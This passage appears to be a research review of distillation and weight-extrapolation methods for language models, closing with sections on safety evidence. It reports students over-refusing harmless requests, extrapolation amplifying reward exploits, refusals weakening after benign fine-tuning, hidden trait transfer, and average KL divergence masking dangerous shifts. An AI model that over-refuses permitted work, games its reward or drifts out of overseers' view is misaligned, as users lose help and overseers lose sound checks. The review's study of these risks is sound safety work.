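Chen, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, use a trust region and also go past the teacher. Their method, ERPD, needs no larger model. The starting model writes responses to 1,000 problems, and heavy training on that fixed batch, with only a loose restraint, turns a copy of it into the teacher. This copy scores higher but has drifted a long way, and much of the drift does not help. ERPD then goes back to the starting model and trains it to solve

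$$\min_\pi\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_T)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{S_0})\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\pi_{S_0}$ is the starting model. In practice, clipping and a small number of steps stand in for the limit.

Each token's score is the log-ratio between the teacher and the starting model, and it stays fixed during training. This score is ExOPD's extra term without the term that matches the student to the teacher. It doesn't penalize the student for moving past the teacher, so only the clipping and the short training limit how far the student goes.

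Chen and colleagues compared this fixed score with the ordinary OPD score on the February 2025 round of HMMT. The teacher, which was the same size as the student, reached 61.0. The student reached 65.1 after 10 steps with the fixed score, and 61.2 with the ordinary one. Some of this gain may have been improvement that the teacher had missed in its own training, rather than an effect of extrapolation. When they loosened the restraint on the teacher's training, the teacher reached 67.6 and its student only 67.1.

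The more distinctive result is that the student gained more points than the teacher for each unit of KL divergence from the original model. The original model averaged 67.9 on three competitions. After one round, the teacher averaged 73.8 at a divergence of 0.041 nats per token, and its student averaged 71.1 at 0.010. Because the student had moved so little, the process could start again from there, and after three rounds the student reached 76.4 at 0.037. Training the teacher for a second round without distillation gave 74.0 at 0.054. Chen and colleagues used one of the three competitions to choose between training settings, which probably inflates all of these scores somewhat, including those of the teachers.

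## Extrapolating weights and checking the result against correct answers

Almost every method so far extrapolates a model's outputs, but an older technique extrapolates its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Unlike ExOPD's target, the result is an ordinary model, so anyone can sample its responses and grade them before training a student on it.

### ExPO

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, introduced a simple version called ExPO. It takes a checkpoint $\theta_0$ from before a stage of training and a checkpoint $\theta_1$ from after it, and goes further along the difference:

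$$\theta_2=\theta_1+\alpha(\theta_1-\theta_0)$$

The idea came from averaging models. A mixture of two checkpoints' weights usually performs somewhere between them, so $\theta_1$ might itself be a mixture of $\theta_0$ and a better model further along the same line. If Ω measures the quality that training was meant to improve, then for a small step

$$\Omega(\theta_2)\approx\Omega(\theta_1)+\alpha\,\nabla\Omega(\theta_1)\cdot(\theta_1-\theta_0).$$

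The step helps if quality was still rising in that direction when training stopped. The formula can't show whether it was.

The coefficient α in ExPO corresponds to λ − 1 in ExOPD. The two methods would give the same model if log-probabilities changed linearly with the weights, but in a neural network this is only approximately true. ExPO subtracts one set of weights from another, so it cannot use a teacher of a different size.

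Zheng and colleagues applied ExPO to twelve open chat models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, all trained on preferences between responses. They chose α between 0.1 and 0.5 using a reward model that had not been used to train the chat models. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers, the win rate rose for all twelve, by 4.4 points on average. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for GPT-4's preference for long answers, rose by only 2.1 points on average and 4.5 at most. Zheng and colleagues warn that ExPO can amplify length bias along with real improvements.

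A better-trained checkpoint did not always give a better direction. They trained one model on different shares of the same preference data, then extrapolated each result:

| Share of the data | Length-controlled win rate | After ExPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% |

An average score can also hide how extrapolation affects separate skills. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied ExPO after ordinary fine-tuning on example answers in *Extrapolation Merging*. With α at 0.5, one fine-tuned version of Qwen2-7B gained 3.3 points on average over five benchmarks. The whole gain came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the score rose from 41.6 to 58.3, while the changes on the other four cancelled out. They also chose α by the scores on these same benchmarks, which favours a value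 that happens to do well on one of them.

### ExPO compared with ExOPD

Yang and colleagues ran ExPO on their Qwen3-4B specialists, trying α at 0.25 and 0.5:

| Setting | Teacher | ExPO | ExOPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One teacher, mathematics | 46.0 | 45.8 | 48.0 |
| One teacher, code | 61.2 | 61.0 | 62.1 |
| Two teachers, mathematics | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 |
| Two teachers, code | 61.2 | 62.6 | 62.0 |

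With one teacher, ExPO barely changed the scores. With two, it trailed ExOPD by 2.7 points in mathematics but led by 0.6 points on code, mostly because of MBPP+, where it scored 72.0 against 70.6. Sampling alone could produce a lead that small. Still, ExPO needed no training beyond the teachers' own, so even a tie would count in its favour.

The two-teacher version hardly tests extrapolation, however. Yang and colleagues first averaged the two teachers' weights and then extrapolated the average away from the original model. If $\Delta_m$ and $\Delta_c$ are the changes that RL made in the mathematics and code teachers, the result is

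$$\theta_0+\frac{1+\alpha}{2}(\Delta_m+\Delta_c).$$

Averaging halves each teacher's change, and extrapolation only partly restores it, to a weight of 0.625 at α = 0.25 and 0.75 at α = 0.5. The merged model therefore goes past a teacher only where the two changes point the same way. This may explain why it lost some of the mathematics teacher's skill. Its gain on code could come from something useful in the mathematics training, but the experiment does not separate the two teachers' contributions.

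### How straight the path is

Weight extrapolation assumes that further training would have kept moving the weights in a straight line. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, tested this for RL with outcome rewards. They fitted a straight line to each weight's value during training and measured the fit by R², the share of the variation the line accounts for. In their main run, over 70% of weights had an R² above 0.7. Fine-tuning the same base model on example answers gave values around 0.4, close to the average of about 0.44 for a value that wandered at random. The pattern held across 13 set-ups, with models of up to 32 billion parameters and three RL algorithms.

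Their explanation is that outcome rewards are noisy. A correct step gets a bad score if a later mistake spoils the answer, so most of what the model learns about individual tokens from one batch cancels out over many batches. Only the frequent patterns that lead to success keep adding up in the same direction. To check this, they added noise to ordinary fine-tuning. The median R² rose from 0.43 to as much as 0.58, but fell again when they added too much noise.

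A fairly straight path is enough for a limited extrapolation. When Wang and colleagues extrapolated the weights along a line through the checkpoints at steps 0 and 300, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose until about the equivalent of step 900, then fell. The line's slope includes some error, and following the line three times as far triples the resulting error in the weights.

They addressed this by alternating extrapolation with RL training. A schedule of 20 RL steps followed by 100 extrapolated steps passed 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 RL steps, compared with 1,100 for standard training. The reduction was smaller for a target of 40%, which took 900 RL steps on a schedule of 100 RL and 100 extrapolated steps, and about 1.6 times as many with standard training.

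A better estimate of the direction also helps. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents RELEX, a method that uses all the checkpoints from the first part of a run. For each block of weights, it finds the one direction that accounts for most of the change, fits a line to the movement along that direction and discards the rest as noise. Using the first 100 of 500 RL steps, RELEX produced a version of Qwen3-8B-Base that scored 87.4% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 88.5% for the full run and 85.5% for ExPO with the same amount of training.

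How far the line can be followed depends on the model and on how many steps RELEX observes:

| Model | Steps observed | Step 400 | Step 500 | Step 750 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50 | 86.2% | 84.7% | 57.4% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 125 | 86.6% | 87.5% | 88.0% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 50 | 83.8% | 84.1% | 82.5% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 125 | 84.9% | 83.7% | 73.8% | 50.9% |

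Qwen3-8B-Base scored 73.9% before any RL, so the longest extrapolation from 50 steps left it far worse than it began. Observing more steps fixed the decline in the 8-billion-parameter model but worsened it in the 4-billion-parameter one. Wei and colleagues suggest that the main direction drifts more during training in some models than in others. A developer would have to test the extrapolated models on problems with known answers, because the straight-line fit showed no sign of these declines.

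### The RISE cycle

Li, Yavuz and Joty (2026), in *RISE*, make that return to real training part of every iteration. They also use the extrapolated weights as a teacher, where ExPO would use them as the finished model. One iteration has three steps:

1. The model writes eight responses to each prompt, and RL with an outcome reward changes its weights to $\theta'$. The algorithm is GRPO, which compares each response's reward with the average for the same prompt.
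2. The software extrapolates from an older set of weights, called the anchor, through $\theta'$:
$$\theta_{\text{future}}=\theta_{\text{anchor}}+\beta(\theta'-\theta_{\text{anchor}})$$
3. The extrapolated model scores the responses from the first step, and a few distillation updates move $\theta'$ toward its probabilities.

The next iteration starts from the distilled model. The coefficient β starts at 1.2 and falls steadily to 1 by the end of training. The anchor is either the model from the previous iteration or a running average that moves 10% of the way toward the current model each time. Li and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence as the distillation loss. It compares each distribution with the average of the two and never exceeds log 2, so a token with an extreme probability ratio cannot dominate the loss.

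A second version of RISE extrapolates log-probabilities. It computes its target with ExOPD's formula, using $\theta'$ as the teacher and the anchor as the reference model. Unlike ExOPD, which keeps the same teacher throughout, RISE builds a new one at every iteration from the model's latest progress.

The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | GRPO alone | RISE, weights | RISE, log-probabilities |
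|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 43.2 | 60.0 | 62.7 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.3 | 45.4 | 49.2 | 50.2 |
| OLMo3-7B | 27.7 | 47.6 | 53.7 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 17.7 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 29.2 |

Li and colleagues repeated two of these comparisons over three training runs, which few of the papers on extrapolation do. RISE averaged 62.4 against 60.1 for GRPO on the 8-billion-parameter model, and 49.6 against 45.1 on the 1.7-billion-parameter one. Scores varied by only 0.2 to 0.4 points between runs, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. An iteration of RISE takes 1.3 to 1.6 times as long as one of GRPO, but extra computation does not account for the gains, because giving GRPO a second pass over each batch raised its scores only to 60.5 and 47.3.

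On code, RISE learned faster than GRPO but finished at about the same accuracy. The weight version did better than GRPO on two tests that require acting over many turns. It completed 84.4% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, compared with 75.0% for GRPO. In a simulated web shop, it made 74.2% of purchases correctly, compared with 63.3% for GRPO.

The size of the mathematics gains depends heavily on the anchor. With the previous iteration's model as the anchor, the log-probability version gave Qwen3-1.7B a score of 46.2, lower than GRPO reached with a second pass. Using the running average instead raised the score to 50.2. OLMo3-7B did better with the previous model (56.4) than with the running average (50.1). Li and colleagues report the better choice for each model family in their main results, so someone training a new model should expect to try both.

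### Why the extrapolated weights are not enough

Li and colleagues also tried skipping the distillation and continuing from the extrapolated weights. Training stayed stable, but the averages were 60.3 for Qwen3-8B and 45.6 for Qwen3-1.7B, almost the same as for GRPO alone. Scores improved on some benchmarks and got worse on others.

If the anchor is the previous iteration's model, extrapolating by 1.2 only makes each RL update 20% larger. If the anchor is a running average, extrapolating has an effect similar to the momentum the optimiser already applies.

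It is harder to explain why distillation toward the same weights helps. A student that matched its teacher perfectly would become the extrapolated model, and continuing from that model brought almost no improvement. The benefit therefore cannot come only from having a better teacher to copy, although Li and colleagues' theory rests on the teacher being closer to the optimum. It must also depend on how the student's weights change during distillation. Li and colleagues suggest that the teacher's probabilities spread a single reward over many tokens and that the short distillation stage filters out much of the noise in the weights. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments do not test them separately.

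### Repeated extrapolation without a check

Removing the RL step has a much larger effect. When Li and colleagues extrapolated only along the changes made by distillation, training collapsed within 60 steps. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 2.4%, and the average response grew from about 2,000 tokens to the limit of about 8,000. One-round distillation can also produce runaway response length, but here each round's output set the direction of the next.

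This can compound quickly. Suppose β is 1.2, the anchor is the running average, and the student fully reaches its teacher in every round. Each round multiplies the gap between student and anchor by 1.2. The anchor then closes 10% of that gap, leaving it 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times as large as it was before the round. The gap doubles every nine rounds and is about 100 times as large after 60, even if the first step was pure noise. In practice, the gap would grow more slowly because β declines and the student covers only part of the distance to its teacher.

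If the anchor never moved, four rounds of extrapolation at λ = 1.2 would have the same effect on probabilities as one round at λ = 2.07. Fang and colleagues saw ExOPD fall below plain OPD at about that value, so a small coefficient offers little protection if it is applied repeatedly.

Outcome rewards interrupt the compounding because each iteration measures again which responses succeed. If the last extrapolation made wrong answers more common, the next RL update pushes against them. It also pushes against runaway length, because a response that reaches the length limit before giving an answer earns no reward. Outcome rewards don't protect against problems they fail to penalize. Li and colleagues note that if a model can exploit its reward, extrapolation will amplify the exploit too.

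### Why the safe distance shrinks

Even with a sound direction, the room for extrapolation runs out as training proceeds. Suppose the weights move in a straight line from the starting model to the best one, and training has covered a fraction $p$ of the way. Extrapolating from the start by a factor β gives a model closer to the best one than the current model is only if

$$1<\beta<\frac{2}{p}-1.$$

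Halfway along, β can be anything up to 3. At 80% of the way the limit is 1.5, and at 90% it is 1.22.

Li and colleagues checked this on Qwen3-1.7B by extrapolating saved GRPO checkpoints away from the original model. At step 50, β = 2 raised the AIME 2024 score by 7.3 points. At step 100 the same β lowered it by 15 points, and at step 200 even β = 1.5 lowered it by 7.7. Values of β up to 1.2 never lowered the score and raised it by 2 to 4 points at steps 100 to 200, though gains that small could be due to chance.

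The shrinking is clear in these results, but overshooting the best model may not be the cause. If the weights moved in a straight line at a steady pace, doubling the change at step 100 would give the weights at step 200, and real training reaches step 200 without losing 15 points. The path probably bends, so the extrapolated model ends up off it. In these runs, a single direction accounted for only 68% of the variation in the weights' movement, and three directions for about 87%. The limit also varies widely between runs, since Wang and colleagues could extrapolate three times as far from step 300 before accuracy peaked.

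This is why RISE lowers β over time. On Qwen3-8B, three ways of lowering it gave averages between 62.0 and 63.0, compared with 61.8 when β was fixed at 1.2. A run that started with β at 2.0 diverged even though β was falling.

### Using correct answers to decide when to trust a teacher

RISE uses correct answers to set the direction. Other methods use them to evaluate or inform an existing teacher, as the filter in *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* does. If a wrong response contains many tokens that post-training made more likely, ExOPD would reinforce those tokens, while this kind of filter would drop the response. But the reward checks only the final answer, so a response that reaches the right answer through a bad step passes, and the student still learns from that step according to the teacher's scores.

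A teacher that knows the correct solution does not always give useful scores either. Li and colleagues compared RISE with three methods in which the model acts as its own teacher. If at least one of the model's eight responses to a prompt is correct, these methods show that solution to a slowly updated copy of the model, which then scores all eight. Such a teacher was available for about 85% of prompts with Qwen3-8B and 70% with Qwen3-1.7B. Adding a KL loss toward this teacher lowered the mathematics average from GRPO's 60.0 to 55.9 on the 8B model and from 45.4 to 43.2 on the 1.7B model. The other two methods use the teacher only to adjust how strongly RL rewards each token, and they stayed within about two points of GRPO. A model that has seen the solution may favour tokens that make sense only to someone who already knows the answer.

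These methods provide no training signal on a problem where all eight responses fail. GRPO doesn't either, because every response then earns the same reward, which equals the average. RISE's teacher can still score those responses, because its direction comes from progress on other problems.

### Where nobody can check the answer

That property suggests an approach to tasks such as writing or open-ended advice, where no program can mark the result. A developer could get the direction from problems with known answers and use the resulting teacher on other prompts as well. The evidence for this is indirect. After training on mathematics alone, RISE averaged somewhat higher than GRPO on three tests of science questions, instruction following and general knowledge, so the extrapolation did not damage those skills. With the weight version on Qwen3-8B, for example, the averages were 72.0 and 70.6.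 But software can check the answers to these tests too, and Li and colleagues did not train on prompts that lack checkable answers.

Zheng and colleagues instead used a separate reward model to choose among a few extrapolated models. Picking one of five values of α gives much less opportunity to exploit the reward model's mistakes than training against it for hundreds of steps. The choice still reflects the reward model's preferences, as the difference between the raw and length-controlled win rates suggests. People could compare samples from the candidates instead, which is practical for a handful of models but not for a new teacher at every iteration.

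Without any judge, a developer can only keep the steps small and few, and watch for signs such as growing length and repetition. A developer watching for these would have noticed the collapse to 2.4%, but would miss a model that becomes steadily more confident in a wrong answer of normal length.

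## Evidence on safety behaviour

The main extrapolation experiments covered little beyond mathematics and code. Yang and colleagues tested ExOPD on both, and Sun and colleagues did the same for REOPD. Monitoring a mathematics run for longer and more repetitive answers does not show whether the student refuses dangerous requests, because mathematics problems contain none. Fang and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that distillation can pass on a teacher's biased or harmful behaviour, and add that their mathematics tests do not assess this. So far, no test of refusals, honesty or staying within instructions has been found for a student trained with ExOPD or a closely related method.

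The evidence on weight extrapolation is slightly broader. Zheng and colleagues describe ExPO's models as "better-aligned", meaning that judges preferred their answers. They also ran six tests, one of which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The average score rose slightly for most models, but scores on the falsehood test could still have fallen.

The nearest direct evidence comes from on-policy distillation without extrapolation.

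### Refusals after distillation

Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-8B as the teacher on 6,000 prompts, half of them harmful requests and half harmless ones. They compared token-level OPD, where each token's update depends only on the mismatch at that token, with sequence-level OPD, where it also depends on the mismatch at all later tokens. Averaged over three training runs, token-level OPD moved the student's refusal rates toward the teacher's on both kinds of request. Sequence-level OPD made the student refuse nearly all requests, including the harmless ones, of which the teacher refused 17.5%. The same happened with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma student and a 27-billion-parameter teacher.

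Both objectives are lowest when the student matches the teacher, so the over-refusal comes from the route that training takes. Strauss and colleagues prove that at each prefix, sequence-level OPD acts like token-level OPD toward an altered teacher,

$$\bar\pi_T(v)\;\propto\;\pi_T(v)\,e^{-K(v)},$$

where $K(v)$ is the reverse KL between the student's and teacher's continuations after token $v$. Refusals are short and formulaic, so the two models agree closely once one has begun. Helpful answers vary far more and leave more room to disagree. Suppose the teacher opens with a refusal 17.5% of the time, and $K$ is 5 nats smaller after a refusal than after an answer. The altered teacher then refuses 97% of the time.

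ExOPD assigns each token credit only for its own score, so it should avoid this bias. The result still shows that a student trained only to match its teacher can refuse far more often than the teacher does.

Students can also benefit from matching their teacher imperfectly. *SafeSteer* (2026) uses a localized form of on-policy distillation with a teacher that the researchers steered toward refusing. That teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the students did not over-refuse.

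Distillation on harmless material can also weaken a student's existing refusals. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distilling on benign tasks made students from several model families more useful but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. All the experiments used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small additions to them, and automated judges did the scoring. Training on mathematics alone may therefore still weaken refusals.

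### Safety that survives later training

A student can pass a safety test and still be fragile. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, used a teacher whose developers had put safety into pretraining, by rewriting unsafe web documents and adding refusals to the training text. They distilled it into SmolLM2-1.7B, an ordinary model of the same size, while also training the student on a standard mix of chat and safety examples. Then they fine-tuned every model for one pass over GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests from four test sets:

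| Model | Harmful compliance before GSM8K | After GSM8K | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-pretrained model, after chat and safety training | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| Student, chat and safety training only | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| Student, OPD from a teacher with ordinary safety training | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1% |
| Student, trained on text from the safety-pretrained teacher | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
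| Student, OPD from the safety-pretrained teacher | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |

Before the mathematics training, all the students looked safe. Afterwards, only the student with both the safety-pretrained teacher and on-policy training kept most of its refusals. It also kept the general ability that the teacher lacked.

The advantage shrank with students from another model family. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, a 3-billion-parameter Llama student had a harmful compliance rate of 11.6%, compared with 18.7% for one given ordinary safety training. The advantage disappeared when a fifth or more of the later fine-tuning data was harmful. Only one safety-pretrained teacher was available. The main measures also don't include refusals of harmless requests, so some of the safety could be over-refusal.

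The second row may be the most relevant to extrapolation. After one pass over school mathematics, a model with ordinary safety training complied with harmful requests more than five times as often. The teachers in the ExOPD experiments had also trained on mathematics, though by RL instead of on written solutions.

### Why a small average KL can hide a grave change

Several methods limit how far a student moves, or report its KL divergence as a sign that it has not moved much. This number is averaged over prompts and usually over tokens, so it gives little weight to rare events.

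Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is a dangerous request, which the teacher refuses 99% of the time and the student 50% of the time. In a million conversations, the teacher would help with 1 dangerous request and the student with 50. As in the first example of reverse KL, the divergence at the choice between refusing and complying is 1.61 nats. Averaged over all prompts, this adds 0.00016 nats per response, or about 0.0000003 nats per token if responses average 500 tokens. SAVOR, the method that adapts its limit to each batch, allows an average of 0.02 nats per token, about 60,000 times as much.

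This counts only the divergence at the choice itself. If the student starts to comply, the teacher may disagree little with the later tokens, so they would not make the change much easier to see. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, where refusals begin, and that most of the KL divergence from the model before that training occurs there. Further into a harmful answer, such a teacher predicts much the same text as a model without the training. The total divergence would then stay close to 1.61 nats and average only 0.003 nats per token, even on a test set made up entirely of dangerous requests.

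Seriously harmful responses to ordinary prompts are just as hard to detect. If their share rises from 1 in 100,000 under the teacher to 1 in 1,000 under the student, the reverse KL for the whole response can be as low as 0.004 nats. A sample of 1,000 student responses would also contain none of them 37% of the time.

D²-OPD partly addresses the problem by applying a hard limit at each position instead of on average. But at its usual setting, the limit still allows the target to raise the probability of complying with a dangerous request from 1% to 36%, and it covers only prefixes seen in training. A mathematics run has no dangerous requests among its prompts, so its KL doesn't measure how the model's responses to them change.

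### Subliminal learning

Traits can also pass from teacher to student through text unrelated to those traits, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) named subliminal learning. In one example recounted in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they prompted a teacher to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. Students fine-tuned on the numbers sometimes became obsessed with cats too. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it with Qwen2.5-7B.

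The effect depended on shared initialisation. Cloud and colleagues did not see it when the teacher and student came from different base models. A simplified calculation shows why a common starting point matters. Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let the matrix $J$ describe how a model's outputs on the student's training text respond to small weight changes. If the student starts from the teacher's old weights, their outputs differ by about $J\Delta$. One small step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where η is the step size, and

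$$\Delta\cdot\big(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\big)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

Whatever the text is about, the student never moves against the teacher's overall change, and usually moves partly along it. If the two models start from different points, the gap in their outputs also includes every older difference between them, and the guarantee no longer holds. The calculation covers only the overall change, so it does not show that any particular trait will transfer.

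ExOPD also works best when the teacher and student share a starting point, and in that setting extrapolation multiplies the first step by λ, along with any unrelated traits that step carries. This concern is still theoretical, because the students in Cloud and colleagues' experiments were trained on teacher-written text rather than with OPD.

Later papers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA. Its experiments use open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. If this is right, the risk is lower for students that train all their weights. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that traits transfer in clusters. Students picked up a group of similar traits early in training, and the effects became more specific to the teacher's own traits later. Testing only for the trait a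 developer has in mind could therefore miss similar ones.

### Drift toward using tools

A more ordinary kind of drift appeared when Shen, Chen and Mao (2026), in *Behavior Leverage Imbalance in Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, combined two teachers. One specialised in calling software tools and the other in answering directly. Both came from Qwen3.5-9B, as did the student. The first two columns below come from a tool-use benchmark, and the last from a separate multiple-choice test:

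| Model | Called a tool when it should have answered | Called a tool when needed | Recognised that it could not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.2% | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Fine-tuned on the same mixed data | 4.9% | 75.5% | 63.1% |
| Distilled from both teachers | 13.7% | 91.4% | 52.9% |
| Distilled with Soft Clamp | 9.0% | 87.5% | 49.7% |

Distillation nearly doubled unnecessary tool calls, but overall accuracy rose from 80.7% to 88.9%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem. The data mix alone cannot be the cause, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same mix made unnecessary calls rarer. The last column is the closest these experiments come to measuring honesty, and the distilled students did worse on it than the original model.

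The training loss did not predict the student's final behaviour. Examples from the tool-call teacher contributed fewer tokens than those from the other teacher, and their average divergence was lower. Shen and colleagues argue that where a divergence occurs matters more than how large it is. The marker that opens a tool call is a single token, but it determines what kind of response follows, while most tokens in a direct answer affect only a phrase. The probability the student assigned to this marker on examples needing a direct answer did track the final behaviour. It was 0.164 after plain distillation and 0.135 with Soft Clamp, which scales down any token divergence that exceeds a multiple of the batch average.

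The drift also appeared in longer interactions. In a simulated multi-turn test, the student repeated an identical tool call on 16.7% of turns after plain distillation and on 11.1% with Soft Clamp. All these figures come from single training runs on one base model, and Shen and colleagues do not claim to have proved the cause. They also did not extrapolate past the teacher. If a tool-call teacher's log-ratio is largest at the opening marker, which seems likely, setting λ above 1 would push the student hardest at the token where the drift began.

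### Scaling alignment while the model writes

Researchers scaled the effect of alignment training before anyone distilled the result into a student. Emulated fine-tuning (Mitchell et al., 2023) takes the log-ratio between a small model's probabilities after and before fine-tuning, and adds it to a large model's log-probabilities before choosing each token. For a single token, this gives Direct-OPD's target with α = 1. The method also let users shift the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness without retraining. Decoding-time realignment (Liu, Guo et al., 2024) combines an aligned model with its reference model, using the same formula as ExOPD's target for a single token. It was meant to show developers what a stronger or weaker KL penalty would have produced, so that they could choose one before training again.

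A developer can therefore sample from ExOPD's target before training any student, by running the teacher and the reference model side by side. Grading the target's answers to dangerous and harmless requests at several values of λ would take far less compute than distilling a student at each value. This would reveal a target that is already unsafe, but not what the student would learn from it.

### Stronger or distorted

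The hopeful argument is simple. If post-training taught the teacher to refuse dangerous requests, going further in the same direction should make it refuse more of them. But it may have taught the teacher to refuse some harmless requests as well. With invented rates, and treating each response as a choice between refusing and answering, the targets are:

| Refusal rate | Reference model | Teacher | λ = 1.25 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2 |
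|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 40% | 90% | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| Harmless requests | 1% | 5% | 7% | 11% | 22% |

This might be a good trade-off at λ = 1.25. By λ = 2, the model has achieved most of the possible gain in safety but refuses more than a fifth of harmless requests.

Related methods offer some support for the hopeful view. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) identifies a direction in a model's activations associated with safety and edits the weights to shift activations slightly along it. This consistently increased refusals of harmful prompts, and the models still answered harmless ones. However, the direction was chosen to isolate safety, whereas a log-ratio includes everything that post-training changed. *NLSR* (2024) is closer to ExOPD's approach. It applies ExPO's formula to LoRA weights from safety training to build what it calls a "super-aligned" model, then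 uses that model to guide the repair of models after harmful fine-tuning. Neither method trains a student toward an extrapolated target.

There is direct evidence that extrapolation distorts a student's behaviour, but only for behaviour other than safety, such as the formatting errors that Li, Jiang and colleagues planted. It is reasonable to expect a bad habit in refusing requests to grow in the same way, but no one has shown that it does.

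Extrapolation may also strengthen mainly the start of a refusal. If safety training mostly changed the model's predictions for the first few tokens of a response, the log-ratio is large there and close to zero afterwards. Multiplying it would make the model more likely to open with a refusal, but would hardly help it stop once it had begun a harmful answer.

The effect of extrapolation on safety behaviour depends largely on the reference model. If it is a base model, as in two of Fang and colleagues' pairs, the log-ratio includes the effect of any later safety training. If it has already had post-training, as in Yang and colleagues' same-size experiments, its refusals largely cancel out, leaving only any change that RL on mathematics made to them. If RL weakened refusals, extrapolation would weaken them further. Shang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on GSM8K raised harmful compliance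 from 2.6% to 14.2%. If RL had the same effect, then for a single choice between refusing and complying, the target would comply 21% of the time at λ = 1.25 and 51% at λ = 2. RL may well disturb refusals less than fine-tuning on written solutions does, but Yang and colleagues' benchmarks would not detect the difference.
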